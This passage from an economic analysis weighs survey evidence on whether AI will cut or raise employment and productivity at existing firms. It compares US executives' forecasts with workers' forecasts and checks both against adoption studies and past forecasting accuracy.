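| Productivity, executives in four countries | +1.44% | +0.92% | 0.52 points |
| Productivity, US executives only | +2.25% | +0.92% | 1.33 points |

The headline figures therefore understate the American gap by almost a third for employment and by more than half for productivity. Yotzov and colleagues report both the American and the pooled executive figures when they discuss the workers' answers, but the abstract gives only the pooled ones. The US comparison also excludes the unweighted Australian data, and the two surveys were only a month apart.

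### Counting a large effect as 5% or 15%

The pooled results show how much the averages depend on counting every "large" answer as 7.5%. For employment, 18% of firms expected a small cut, 8% a large cut and about 11% a gain. The published average of −0.68% implies that roughly 9% of firms expected a small gain and 2% a large one. The table shows the employment and productivity averages recalculated with other values for a large effect, keeping small effects at 2.5%. The productivity figures assume that the roughly 3% of firms expecting a fall all expected a small one.

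| Value given to a large effect | Employment | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.53% | +1.15% |
| 7.5% (as published) | −0.68% | +1.45% |
| 10% | −0.83% | +1.75% |
| 15% | −1.13% | +2.35% |

The size of the employment forecast depends heavily on the values assigned to small and large answers. The average is negative whatever those two values are, provided that gains and cuts count equally, because cuts outnumber gains among both the small and the large answers. Counting them equally might be wrong, since a firm cannot cut more than 100% of its staff but can grow by more than that. Even so, if large cuts averaged 7.5%, large gains would have to average more than 40% to make the forecast positive.

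Yotzov and colleagues report the workers' averages but not the share choosing each answer, so the same calculation cannot be done for workers. If a large effect counted as 15%, the workers' employment forecast would turn negative only if those choosing large cuts outnumbered those choosing large gains by more than six percentage points. Small gains would then have to outnumber small cuts by at least 36 points to produce the published average of +0.45%, which is possible but unlikely.

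The US gap would be roughly 1.4 points if a large effect means 5%, and 2.4 points if it means 15%. This assumes that the US executives' employment forecast changes in the same proportion as the pooled one, and that the workers' forecast stays at +0.45%.

### Random variation is too small to explain the gap

The pooled answer shares give a rough estimate of the random variation in the American gap. If American executives' answers were as spread out as the pooled answers, the standard error for 1,100 equally weighted firms would be about 0.08 points.

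Employment weighting makes the true standard error larger, because a few big companies can dominate the average. If it makes the 1,100 firms only as informative as 110, the standard error rises to 0.25 points. The workers' standard error is at most 0.14 points before reweighting. Combining 0.25 and 0.14 gives a 90% interval of about 1.2 to 2.1 points for the employment gap. On the same assumptions, the interval for the productivity gap is about 0.9 to 1.8 points.

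### An online panel of workers

Sampling error does not include errors that arise when the wrong people answer or when people don't take the questions seriously. The Atlanta Fed checks the identities of the executives it surveys, but nobody can do this for the workers. According to WFH Research's *About our survey and respondents*, commercial survey providers find the workers through aggregators of people who have signed up for internet surveys in general. An interest in AI therefore did not draw them to this survey. Pretending to be an employee is also less of a problem than pretending to be a chief executive, since most people of working age have a job they can describe.

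Careless answers are a bigger risk. *SWAA January 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports dropping about 16% of the sample for answering too fast, and roughly another 12% fail the attention checks. Some careless respondents will still get through. If their answers are spread evenly over the five options, they average zero and pull both of the workers' forecasts towards zero. Removing these respondents would then widen the employment gap and narrow the productivity gap.

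The result is different if careless people tend to choose the first option. WFH Research's *March 2026 SWAA Questionnaire* (2026), which uses the December wording for these questions, lists a large positive influence first. If 6% of workers ticked that box without thinking and the rest averaged zero, the average would be +0.45%, which equals the workers' entire employment forecast. But the same habit would also inflate their productivity forecast, which was already well below the executives'. Correcting for it would therefore narrow the employment gap but widen the productivity gap.

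Barrero and colleagues also warn that the survey may over-represent people who are comfortable with technology, even after reweighting. This bias probably raises the productivity forecast, and it could raise or lower the employment forecast.

### Government employees and large firms

The American executives represent private businesses. In May 2026, the Atlanta Fed (2026) estimated national AI spending for the year at about $280 billion by multiplying the $2,068 per employee that firms expected to spend by the number of private nonfarm employees. The SWAA puts its AI questions to all wage and salary employees, and its list of industries includes government and education. Tax inspectors and state school teachers therefore have to estimate AI's effect on their employer's sales per worker, a question that hardly makes sense for their jobs.

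Government employees, who make up about 15% of Americans on a payroll, cannot account for the whole employment gap, however they answered. If they all chose "no material impact", the averages for private-sector workers would be about +0.53% for employment and +1.08% for productivity. If they all chose the most positive answer about jobs, the private-sector average for employment would be −0.79%, still 0.4 points above the executives' forecast.

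The difference in weighting methods probably explains little of the gap. A representative sample of workers has much the same effect as weighting firms by employment, because it will contain about a thousand times as many people from a company with 10,000 staff as from one with ten. The SWAA's weights match the population by age, sex, education and earnings but not by size of employer, so some mismatch in employer size is possible. In the British regression, executives at firms ten times larger expected job cuts about 0.46 points deeper. If the same held in America, then even after weighting, the workers' employers would have to be several thousand times smaller than the executives' firms to produce a gap of 1.64 points.

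### What workers may have thought the question meant

Workers and executives may have had different technologies in mind. The March questionnaire introduces generative AI with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Respondents answered questions about how they used such tools, or why they didn't, before questions about the effect of "Artificial Intelligence technologies" on their employer. In the executive surveys, respondents selected the AI technologies their firms used from a list that included machine learning for data processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles. An executive thinking of warehouse robots would expect larger effects on productivity and jobs than a worker thinking of a chatbot. This could make the American executives' forecasts of productivity gains and job losses look more extreme, though only 9% of firms in the four countries used robotics and 3% used autonomous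 vehicles.

The SWAA also has no "don't know" option for these questions. HR Dive's *Employees Say They're Fuzzy on Their Employers' AI Strategy* (2025) cites a Gallup report in which 23% of American workers did not know whether their employer had implemented AI to improve productivity, efficiency and quality. These workers may well choose "no material impact" or guess. If 23% of the SWAA sample did so and their answers averaged zero, the remaining workers expected gains of 0.58% in employment and 1.19% in productivity.

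Workers answered about the past and the future in side-by-side columns of a grid, under a question phrased in the past tense, and some may have ticked the same row in both columns. If half of them did this, and AI had affected their employers no differently from everyone else's, the other half must have forecast a 0.57% rise in employment and a 1.35% rise in productivity to produce the published averages. The layout could therefore hide some of the change that workers expected, especially in productivity.

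The missing word "volume" has the opposite effect, because any worker who counted higher prices as higher sales inflated the workers' productivity forecast and made the gap look smaller than it is.

### Crediting AI with ordinary growth

To answer correctly, a respondent has to estimate how many more or fewer people the employer will have with AI than it would have without it. This is hard, and workers at a growing company may credit AI with hiring that would have happened anyway.

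Executives also seem to confuse AI's effect with ordinary growth, since British firms' forecasts of AI's effect were about 0.05 points less negative for each extra percentage point of employment growth they expected. If workers confused the two only to the same degree, they would have to expect 33 percentage points more employment growth than executives did to produce the American gap. Workers probably know less about why their employer is hiring, so they may confuse the two more often. But to explain the whole gap, about two-thirds of workers would have to have answered one step too high, for example by choosing a small gain instead of no effect.

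WFH Research's March questionnaire could help investigate this because it repeats the employment and productivity questions for other employers in the respondent's industry. If workers expected AI to add staff at their own workplace but not at its competitors, they would probably be viewing their own employer too favourably. If they expected increases at both, they might instead be attributing industry-wide growth to AI.

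### How much of the American gap remains

Both groups also estimated AI's effects over the past three years, which provides another check. American workers put AI's past effect on employment 0.42 points higher than executives did, and its past effect on productivity 0.25 points higher. Some of these differences may reflect what each group saw at work. If they all came from the survey method, and the method distorted the forecasts by the same amounts, subtracting them would leave an employment gap of 1.22 points. The productivity gap would grow, because workers gave the higher figure for the past and the lower one for the future.

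| Assumption | Employment gap | Productivity gap |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.64 points | 1.33 points |
| Government employees all chose no effect and are left out | 1.72 points | 1.17 points |
| 23% of workers did not know, averaged zero and are left out | 1.77 points | 1.06 points |
| Half of workers repeated their answer about the past | 1.76 points | 0.90 points |
| The whole difference in answers about the past comes from the method | 1.22 points | 1.58 points |

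Together, the adjustments for government employees, uninformed workers and repeated answers would cut the productivity gap to about 0.2 points and raise the employment gap to about 2.1 points. This is an extreme case, since some people would belong to more than one of these groups. Still, it means much of the disagreement about productivity could come from workers who had no real forecast to give.

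The employment gap is much harder to attribute to the survey method. Even if workers should have forecast no change in jobs, the gap would still be 1.19 points. With the published coding, a reasonable estimate is that about three-quarters of the American employment gap, or 1.2 points, remains after accounting for differences in method. That is slightly more than the 1.13 points in the headline comparison.

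## Whether AI makes existing firms shrink or grow

American executives and workers disagree far more about staffing than about sales. Executives' productivity and employment forecasts add up to an implied 1.06% increase in output, and workers' forecasts add up to 1.37%. The 0.31-point difference could be entirely due to random variation, since the employment and productivity gaps between the two groups each have a margin of error of about 0.45 points.

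If a company has 1,000 employees who each sell 100 units a year, then on the executives' forecast AI would raise its annual sales to about 101,000 units after three years and reduce its staff to 988, with each person selling more. On the workers' forecast, it would sell about 101,400 units with 1,004 or 1,005 people, and about a third of the extra sales would come from the extra staff.

### Displacement and scale effects in one firm

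AI can change a firm's need for workers in two opposite ways. It reduces that need when it does work that people did (the displacement effect) and increases it when it lets the firm sell more (the scale effect).

Suppose a translation agency has 50 employees who each translate 100 documents a year, and AI raises this to 125 each. The agency can now produce its usual 5,000 documents with 40 people. Whether it keeps the other ten jobs depends on how many more documents it can sell.

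| Documents sold | Displacement effect | Scale effect | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −10 | 0 | 40 |
| 5,500 | −10 | +4 | 44 |
| 6,250 | −10 | +10 | 50 |
| 7,500 | −10 | +20 | 60 |

The agency needs 25% more orders, matching the rise in productivity, to keep all 50 people. If wages were its only cost, AI would cut the cost of a document by 20%. If the agency passed the whole saving on to its customers, it would keep everyone as long as they spent the same total on translation as before, and it would hire if they spent more. Most firms have other costs, which makes it harder to keep everyone. If wages were half the cost, the price could fall by only 10%, but the agency would still need 25% more orders.

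The scale effect is therefore strongest where customers want much more than they can afford, or where AI improves the product enough to attract new customers. Displacement dominates where customers need a fixed amount. A company that must file one set of audited accounts a year will not buy a second audit just because audits have become cheaper. Displacement also dominates if the owners keep the savings as profit.

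A firm can also grow by taking customers from competitors. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of hiring at firms that adopted generative AI, warns that such growth may add no jobs overall. The executive surveys should capture both the growth at one firm and the losses at the other, as long as the firm that loses customers recognises AI as the reason.

In *Generative AI*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Egan says new tasks, such as fitting AI tools into a company's workflow, can also create jobs. These tasks could support the workers' forecast even at a firm whose sales barely grow.

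The arithmetic for the translation agency also applies to the survey forecasts. A firm adds staff if AI raises its output more than its productivity, so the last column below is above 1 for groups that expected more jobs and below 1 for those that expected fewer.

| Respondents | Productivity | Implied output | Output divided by productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workers | +0.92% | +1.37% | 1.5 |
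| Australian executives | +0.92% | +0.96% | 1.0 |
| German executives | +0.87% | +0.81% | 0.9 |
| US executives | +2.25% | +1.06% | 0.5 |
| UK executives | +1.86% | +0.50% | 0.3 |

The ratios in the last column probably reflect what executives plan to do with the savings as much as how customers respond to price. If firms passed on the whole productivity gain in lower prices, the ratios would measure how strongly customers respond, but it is hard to see why British customers would respond only a third as strongly as German ones.

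### Large companies expect cuts, smaller ones slight growth

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 US financial executives similar questions around the end of 2025. Most answered through The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The executives estimated AI's effect on employment and revenue at their own companies in 2025 and 2026.

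| Expected effect of AI in 2026 | 500 or more employees | Fewer than 500 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +1.83% | +1.82% |
| Employment | −0.70% | +0.08% |

Large and small companies expected almost exactly the same gain in revenue, but only the large ones expected to achieve it with fewer people. This resembles the split between American executives and workers. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?*, a March 2026 summary of the study, gives the expected staff cut at large companies as 0.8%, while the revised paper from May gives 0.70%.

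The difference by size, which also appears in the British executives' forecasts, has two plausible explanations. If AI saves a fifth of everyone's time in a payroll department of 50, the company can do without ten people, but a small firm whose only bookkeeper saves the same share of time still needs a bookkeeper. A small firm also has more customers to win from its rivals.

Baslandze and colleagues describe the overall effect on employment as modest. The average across companies was close to zero, but it gives a firm with 20 employees the same weight as one with 20,000. When the researchers weighted the answers to match the American economy, they estimated a loss of about 502,000 jobs in 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 262,000 to 741,000. Finance and high-skill services accounted for about three-quarters of that loss.

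A loss of 502,000 jobs is a little under 0.4% of the workforce. The American executives in the NBER survey forecast a fall of 1.19% over three years, or about 0.4% a year. The CFO study therefore supports their forecast more than its reassuring summary suggests. This support is only partly independent, because both studies surveyed American executives at about the same time and the Atlanta Fed helped run both.

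The study's findings on where productivity gains come from are more favourable to the workers' side. Baslandze and colleagues asked executives why their companies had invested in AI and compared the answers with expected gains in revenue per employee. Companies that rated developing or improving products as a very important reason expected gains for 2026 about 1.2 points higher than other companies did. The difference was 1.1 points for reaching or serving customers better. Production efficiency was also associated with higher expected gains for 2026, but not for 2025. Cutting labour costs made no statistically significant difference in either year.

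These are correlations among about 370 companies, and they explain only a small part of the variation in expected gains. Still, they suggest that many executives see AI mainly as a way to sell more. Half of the companies said AI would not replace any roles, while 44% named roles it would replace, most often in office and administrative support. Selling more does not necessarily mean hiring, since smaller companies expected 1.82% more revenue but only 0.08% more staff.

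One result casts doubt on the near-agreement about output. When Baslandze and colleagues asked directly about output per worker, executives expected a gain of about 3% in 2026, but their answers about revenue and employment implied only 1.8%. Executives may be counting faster work that has not yet produced sales.

If the American productivity forecasts in the NBER survey were too high in the same proportion, the implied increase in output would fall from 1.06% to under 0.2% for executives and from 1.37% to about 1% for workers. The real distortion is probably smaller, because respondents answered a question about sales per employee, which is harder to confuse with working faster.

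### Fewer openings for junior staff

German managers expect AI to reduce hiring, especially of beginners. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy between June and August, asking how the availability of AI would affect hiring over the next two years.

| Expected effect on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
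|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people to supervise AI, but more managers expected to reduce their hiring of experienced people than to increase it. Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment in the survey, randomly giving each manager one of two descriptions of entry-level work. Managers who read about tasks requiring judgement and knowledge of the context were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring someone than those who read about standardised tasks. The threat to potential recruits therefore seems to come from the routine content of many first jobs rather than from their lack of experience itself.

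Rost and Stephany's survey measures whether managers expect to hire more or fewer people, but not how many, or whether headcount will change. A firm that hires eight people a year instead of ten will still grow if only six leave. This may partly explain why so many of these managers expected to hire less while German executives in the NBER survey expected almost no change in employment. Rost and Stephany's sample also overrepresents large German firms, which were the most likely to expect a reduction in hiring.

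The answers also varied with the firm's sales. Among firms whose revenue had fallen and was expected to keep falling, 41.9% expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. A firm with shrinking demand has no use for the extra output that AI makes possible, so AI would mainly displace workers there. As in the British survey, AI may also be an excuse for cuts that firms had planned anyway.

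American payroll records already show a fall in junior employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at companies that used the payroll firm ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and divided them into five groups.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups. In July 2025, shortly before the researchers first published their results, the shortfall by the same measure was 15%. Almost all of the difference came from hiring. Young workers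 in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than before.

These data measure headcount at existing firms, where total employment rose by about 6%. This growth can't be attributed to AI, because the researchers did not know which companies used it, and companies that survive for five years tend to grow faster than average.

The junior shortfall is also small relative to total headcount. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of employees in the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. If AI caused the entire shortfall, it reduced these companies' total headcount by at most 1.2% over three and a half years, not counting any extra hiring of older workers. That maximum is close to the cut American executives forecast for the next three years, but far more than the 0.09% they reported for the last three.

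There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of this gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. Education may be an alternative explanation, or graduates may do more of the work that AI does best. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge all of these problems and call their results descriptive.

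Rost and Stephany also cite more sceptical researchers. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI and weaker junior hiring faded once they allowed for how much of the work people could do from home. Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues attributed most of the weakness in young people's employment to the recession.

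*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* provides stronger causal evidence because it follows firms that adopted AI and uses the timing of their purchasing cycles to separate AI's effect from other changes. Demand at these firms shifted from entry-level workers towards experienced ones with advanced degrees. Such a shift can leave total headcount higher, lower or unchanged.

### What happened at firms that adopted AI

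The forecasts concern total employment at existing firms, which several studies have compared between firms that have adopted AI and other firms. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official employment records. Bonin and colleagues also used Danish payroll records. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) studied European firms. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched the AI spending of 21,559 American firms to employment histories from online professional profiles.

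| Study | Adopters | Effect on adopters' employment |
|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use | No detectable change by December 2024 |
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 | 11% lower by late 2025, relative to trend |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | European firms using AI | No adverse effect |
| Kharazian and colleagues | US firms with high AI spending per employee | 10.2% higher over two years |
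| Kharazian and colleagues | US firms with low AI spending per employee | No significant change |

Humlum and Vestergaard studied 11 occupations that AI chatbots can affect strongly, including software development, accounting and customer support. They found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations as in the United States, but employment, hiring and departures changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces, even for people early in their careers. This is the most direct challenge to the idea that AI caused the American decline, although the data stop at the end of 2024, before much of that decline took place.

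Most chatbot users (85%) said they used the saved time for other tasks. That would explain why employers had not cut staff, and it fits the workers' expectation of small productivity gains without job losses.

Bonin and colleagues reached a different result in the same country. They already found a gap of 6% two years after adoption, about when Humlum and Vestergaard's data end. The studies cover different employers, since Bonin and colleagues followed firms across the economy that reported using any kind of AI.

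Their comparison with earlier trends could also exaggerate the fall, because a firm that grew quickly before 2023 and then slowed for ordinary reasons would appear to lose jobs. Some of the gap could come from this if adopters had been growing faster than other firms. In *Prompting Change*, slides from June 2026, Bonin and colleagues put the two-year fall at about 8%, or about 14% when they reweighted the other firms to resemble the adopters. The estimates consistently show a fall, but its size is uncertain. Employment was rising at both adopters and non-adopters, so the fall means slower growth at adopters, not necessarily a smaller workforce.

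The American spending data point towards growth, but the firms that spent heavily on AI were unusual. They had 27 employees on average, and the typical one had been growing by 8.9% a year, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted. To account for this, Kharazian and colleagues compared adopters with firms that would adopt later, but the two groups' employment already differed in three of the 11 months they checked before adoption.

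The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. By the end of the second year, heavy spenders employed about 57% more people than the comparison implied, though few firms had been in the data that long. These firms spent about $34 a month per employee on AI in their first three months, or roughly $900 a month for a firm of average size. Spending that little is unlikely to have led such a firm to hire 15 more people. A start-up that has just raised money will often buy AI tools and hire at the same time. Two of the three researchers work for Ramp, whose customers supplied the spending data, and the third works for Revelio Labs, which supplied the employment data.

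Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment. If employment did not change, the firms' output also rose by about 4%. The scale effect would then have cancelled displacement at these European firms, as it does at one point in the translation example.

Businesses' own reports also suggest that AI's average effect on employment is close to zero. In a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms said AI had raised their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it and 95.7% said it had made no difference (cited in Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The answers were similar for firms of different sizes, so large companies had not yet begun the cuts that finance chiefs expected. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) likewise shows no large-scale fall in headcount at big American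 companies up to 2025. Egan reports that in Britain 4% of the firms using AI had reduced their workforce because of it.

None of this evidence settles which forecast is right, partly because both forecasts are of small changes. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study could rule out effects on earnings and hours larger than 2%. American executives expected employment to fall by 1.19% across all firms. If that fall occurred only at the 78% of firms using AI, it would average about 1.5% at those firms, which is still too small to rule out with the Danish data. The 0.45% increase that workers expected would be even harder to detect.

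### Jobs that workers say they lost or gained

In a US poll from the summer of 2026, more workers said they had gained a job because of AI than said they had lost one. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 employed adults and described the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion they linked to AI.

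The poll left out people without a job, including anyone who lost one to AI and had not found another. Including them probably would not reverse the result. Unemployment was 4.1% at the time, so about 70% of unemployed people would have to have lost their jobs to AI for the losses to match the gains. Counting people who gave up looking for work could narrow the difference further. The percentages are also based on only about 38 people who lost jobs and 75 who found new kinds of work, and workers often find it hard to know whether AI was the reason.

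The poll does not measure headcount at existing firms. Some of the new jobs may be at AI companies that did not exist in 2023, and others may be at employers that cut more jobs than they created. The poll also misses reductions made by hiring fewer people, because those reductions don't cause anyone to lose a job they could report.

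## Whether executives or workers are better placed to predict

Executives can probably predict better than workers how many people their firms will employ, because they approve the hiring. But they have little experience forecasting AI's effects, and the closest test so far suggests that managers expect AI-related job cuts to happen much sooner than they do. Neither group has a clear advantage in predicting productivity.

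### What each group can see

Workers often know more about how much of the work AI can do, while executives know more about how management will respond. British executives expected most of the job reductions to come from lower hiring, which workers are least able to observe.

Executives and workers differ little in their personal experience of AI. Yotzov and colleagues report that American executives use it for an average of 1.7 hours a week, close to the American workers' 1.8. The executives' average across four countries is 1.5 hours. The questions differed, however, as executives reported their use of any AI technology in a typical week, while workers reported the time they had spent on generative AI in the previous week. The executives' average also depends on counting "more than 5 hours" as 7.5 hours. Counting it as ten would raise the four-country average from 1.5 to about 1.6.

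AI use differs more among the executives themselves. In Britain, 15% of chief executives used AI for more than five hours a week, compared with 3% of finance chiefs. Finance chiefs make up about 64% of the British panel's respondents, so the British forecasts come mainly from people who know the budget well and use AI lightly. That background is reasonable for forecasting headcount but poorer for judging how much better AI will make people at their jobs.

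Heavy use of AI can also mislead forecasters. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 80% of people who used AI in their jobs thought it had improved their own productivity. The share was similar at all levels, from top executives to staff with no management role. But only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. Executives and workers who forecast a firm's productivity from their own experience with a chatbot are therefore likely to overestimate it.

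### Executives' record at forecasting ordinary growth

To show that executives' forecasts deserve attention, Yotzov and colleagues compared the same panels' earlier forecasts of sales and employment growth with the growth their firms reported a year later. Executives make these 12-month forecasts every quarter.

The slope of the relationship was 0.49 for sales and 0.47 for employment, each with a standard error of 0.01. These are almost certainly the British results, because the samples of 35,857 sales forecasts and 40,717 employment forecasts are about what a panel of the DMP's size would produce once each forecast was matched to a later answer.

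The slope of 0.47 means that a firm forecast to grow 10 points faster than another grew only 4.7 points faster on average. Executives can therefore tell the faster-growing firms from the slower ones, but the actual differences are about half as large as they expect. A slope of one would mean that the firm grew the full 10 points faster on average, while a slope of zero would mean that the forecasts contained no information about which firms would grow faster.

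Even with slopes this low, the average forecast can still be right, because the errors can be in the extreme forecasts and cancel out. Suppose firms expect employment to grow by 2% on average, and it does. With a slope of 0.47, firms that expected 12% growth would grow by about 6.7%, and firms that expected to shrink by 8% would shrink by about 2.7%. Halving the executives' AI forecasts because of these slopes would therefore be a mistake.

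One reason for a slope below one is that managers extrapolate too much. *The micro and macro of managerial beliefs*, a study of US managers, found that managers' forecasts of sales growth were right on average but too optimistic at growing firms and too pessimistic at shrinking ones. Managers also underestimated how much sales growth would vary. Careless answers would also lower the slope, even if executives' real expectations were sound.

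The AI forecasts are averages, so accuracy on average matters more for them. *The Decision Maker Panel* (2025), a guide to the British survey, compares the panel's average forecasts with its later average results and finds the forecasts generally quite accurate for sales, prices, employment and investment. They were less accurate during large, unexpected shocks, such as the Covid-19 pandemic and, for prices, the months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

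Yotzov and colleagues also show that growth reported by the American and British panels closely follows official statistics. However, they first adjusted the survey data to have the same average and variability as the official series, which weakens this evidence. The comparison can show that the panels pick up booms and recessions at the right time, but not whether executives routinely overstate or understate growth.

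Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues made similar checks on The CFO Survey in the *Internet Appendix* (2026) to their study of US finance executives. The executives' year-ahead forecasts for 14 sectors closely matched results from 2022 to 2025 for sales revenue, prices, wages and unit costs. The checks did not cover employment. The executives had missed the strong recovery in revenue in 2021, another case of otherwise accurate forecasts failing when conditions changed abruptly.

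### Why this record may not carry over to AI

A company forecasting next year's employment can start from this year's payroll, its order book and an approved budget, but these help little in predicting what AI will do by the end of 2028. Many executives have also had a lot of practice with the survey's ordinary questions. By mid-2024, around 1,000 British firms had answered at least 50 of the monthly surveys. The first British AI forecasts, however, date from early 2025, so none of the panel's three-year forecasts can be fully checked before 2028.

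Even then, it will be hard to say who was right, because no firm can count the employees it would have had without AI. Researchers will have to ask executives for an estimate, so executives will be helping to judge their own forecasts.

The questions also differ in format. For ordinary growth, DMP members describe five scenarios and give each a probability, which lets researchers calculate how uncertain they are. According to the guide to the panel, the more uncertain forecasts are usually less accurate. For AI, executives picked one of five answers, which doesn't distinguish an executive who was almost sure of a small job cut from one who had little idea and chose something near the middle.

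The most serious problem is that errors about AI are likely to be shared. When firms forecast their own sales, some guess too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel out in an average of thousands of firms. But if most executives overestimate how soon AI agents will be able to run an accounts department, surveying more executives will not correct the error. The same applies if workers all underestimate the next generation of tools.

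### Firms have predicted their use of AI better than its results

There is some direct evidence on AI, though it covers much shorter periods. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared the share of US firms that expected to use AI within six months with the share that did. At first, adoption was slower than firms expected. It was then briefly faster, and has lately been close to expectations.

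The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that the average error in predictions of AI use was within 2 percentage points, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. Two points is a fairly large error when few firms use AI. At the beginning of 2025, only about 9% of firms planned to use it within six months (Federal Reserve, 2026).

TechInformed reports that firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. It also reports that in late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were doing so by the second quarter of 2026. Firms seem to have got better at predicting their AI use with practice, although Highfill and Samuels want a longer run of data before calling it a trend.

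Whether a firm will buy AI is easier to predict than what the AI will achieve. Highfill and Samuels also checked whether the reasons early adopters gave in 2019, such as automating work or offering new products, matched later changes in their industries. Sometimes they did, but often there was no clear link. A few adopters could easily succeed without noticeably changing industry-wide data, so this is not evidence that the plans failed.

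Finance executives have trouble estimating even effects that have already happened. Their answers about 2025 show the same mismatch as their productivity forecasts for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues found that executives reported a 1.8% gain for 2025, but the gain calculated from revenue and employment was only 0.6%. The difference may be due to delayed sales, improvements in quality that revenue does not capture, or executives overestimating the gains.

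### McKinsey's test of expected job cuts

McKinsey's surveys come closest to testing the employment forecast. In mid-2025, respondents said what they expected AI to do to their organisation's total employment over the next year. In mid-2026, respondents reported what it had done over the past year and gave a new forecast.

| Effect of AI on total employment over one year | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Expected in 2026 |
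|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Increase | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Don't know | 12% | 13% | 8% |

The number of respondents who reported a decrease in staffing was less than half the number who had expected one. Fewer also reported an increase than had expected one, so respondents had overestimated how much AI would change staffing in either direction. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in the sample is unlikely to explain the result.

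The forecast was more accurate about direction than size. More of these organisations reported decreases (14%) than increases (8%), which fits the executives' forecast in the NBER survey better than the workers'. But in the US Census Bureau's survey, the shares reporting each were almost equal.

The sample limits how far the result applies. McKinsey asked these questions only of people whose organisations regularly used AI. The respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, so small businesses carry less weight than in the executive panels. Because at least 63% of respondents were executives or senior managers, the comparison mainly tests what management expects.

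The measure also has problems. The two surveys were about ten months apart, so the 2026 answers missed the last weeks of the forecast period. That cannot explain much of the shortfall, because if cuts were spread evenly over the year, they would still have reached about 27% of organisations by then. The answers count organisations rather than jobs. A decrease had to be at least 3% to count, so a company that cut 1% or 2% of its staff because of AI belongs under "little or no change". American executives expected cuts of about that size on average over three years.

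Reported decreases were 44% of what respondents had expected, and the balance of decreases over increases was 6 points instead of 19, or about a third. If the American forecast were wrong by similar proportions, the 1.19% cut that executives expected would shrink to between 0.4% and 0.5%. This is only a rough guide, because it treats a shortfall in the number of organisations making cuts as a shortfall in the size of their cuts.

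The cuts may also come later than expected. Companies often need more than a year to redesign work around new software, and the NBER forecast covers three years. McKinsey's respondents seem to expect a delay, since the share predicting a decrease rose to 39% after a year in which most of the expected decreases had not happened. British executives also became more negative about jobs during 2025. The forecast deserves less trust each time managers postpone it, but one missed year is not enough to dismiss it.

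### What employees can predict

Workers' forecasts have not yet been tested in an equivalent way. Workers first gave these forecasts in the SWAA in December 2025, and the three-year forecast period ends in late 2028. But research on other subjects shows that employees know useful things about their employers' future.

Huang, Li and Markov (2020), in *What Do Employees Know?*, studied ratings on the review site Glassdoor that employees gave their company's business outlook for the next six months. The average rating helped predict the company's later operating performance, even after the researchers accounted for other information. It was a better predictor when it came from a larger and more varied group of employees, and it predicted bad news better than good news.

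Employees also know something about the risk to their own jobs. In *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior* (2004), Stephens used a long-running survey of older Americans who had estimated their chance of losing their job. Those who gave higher estimates were more likely to lose it.

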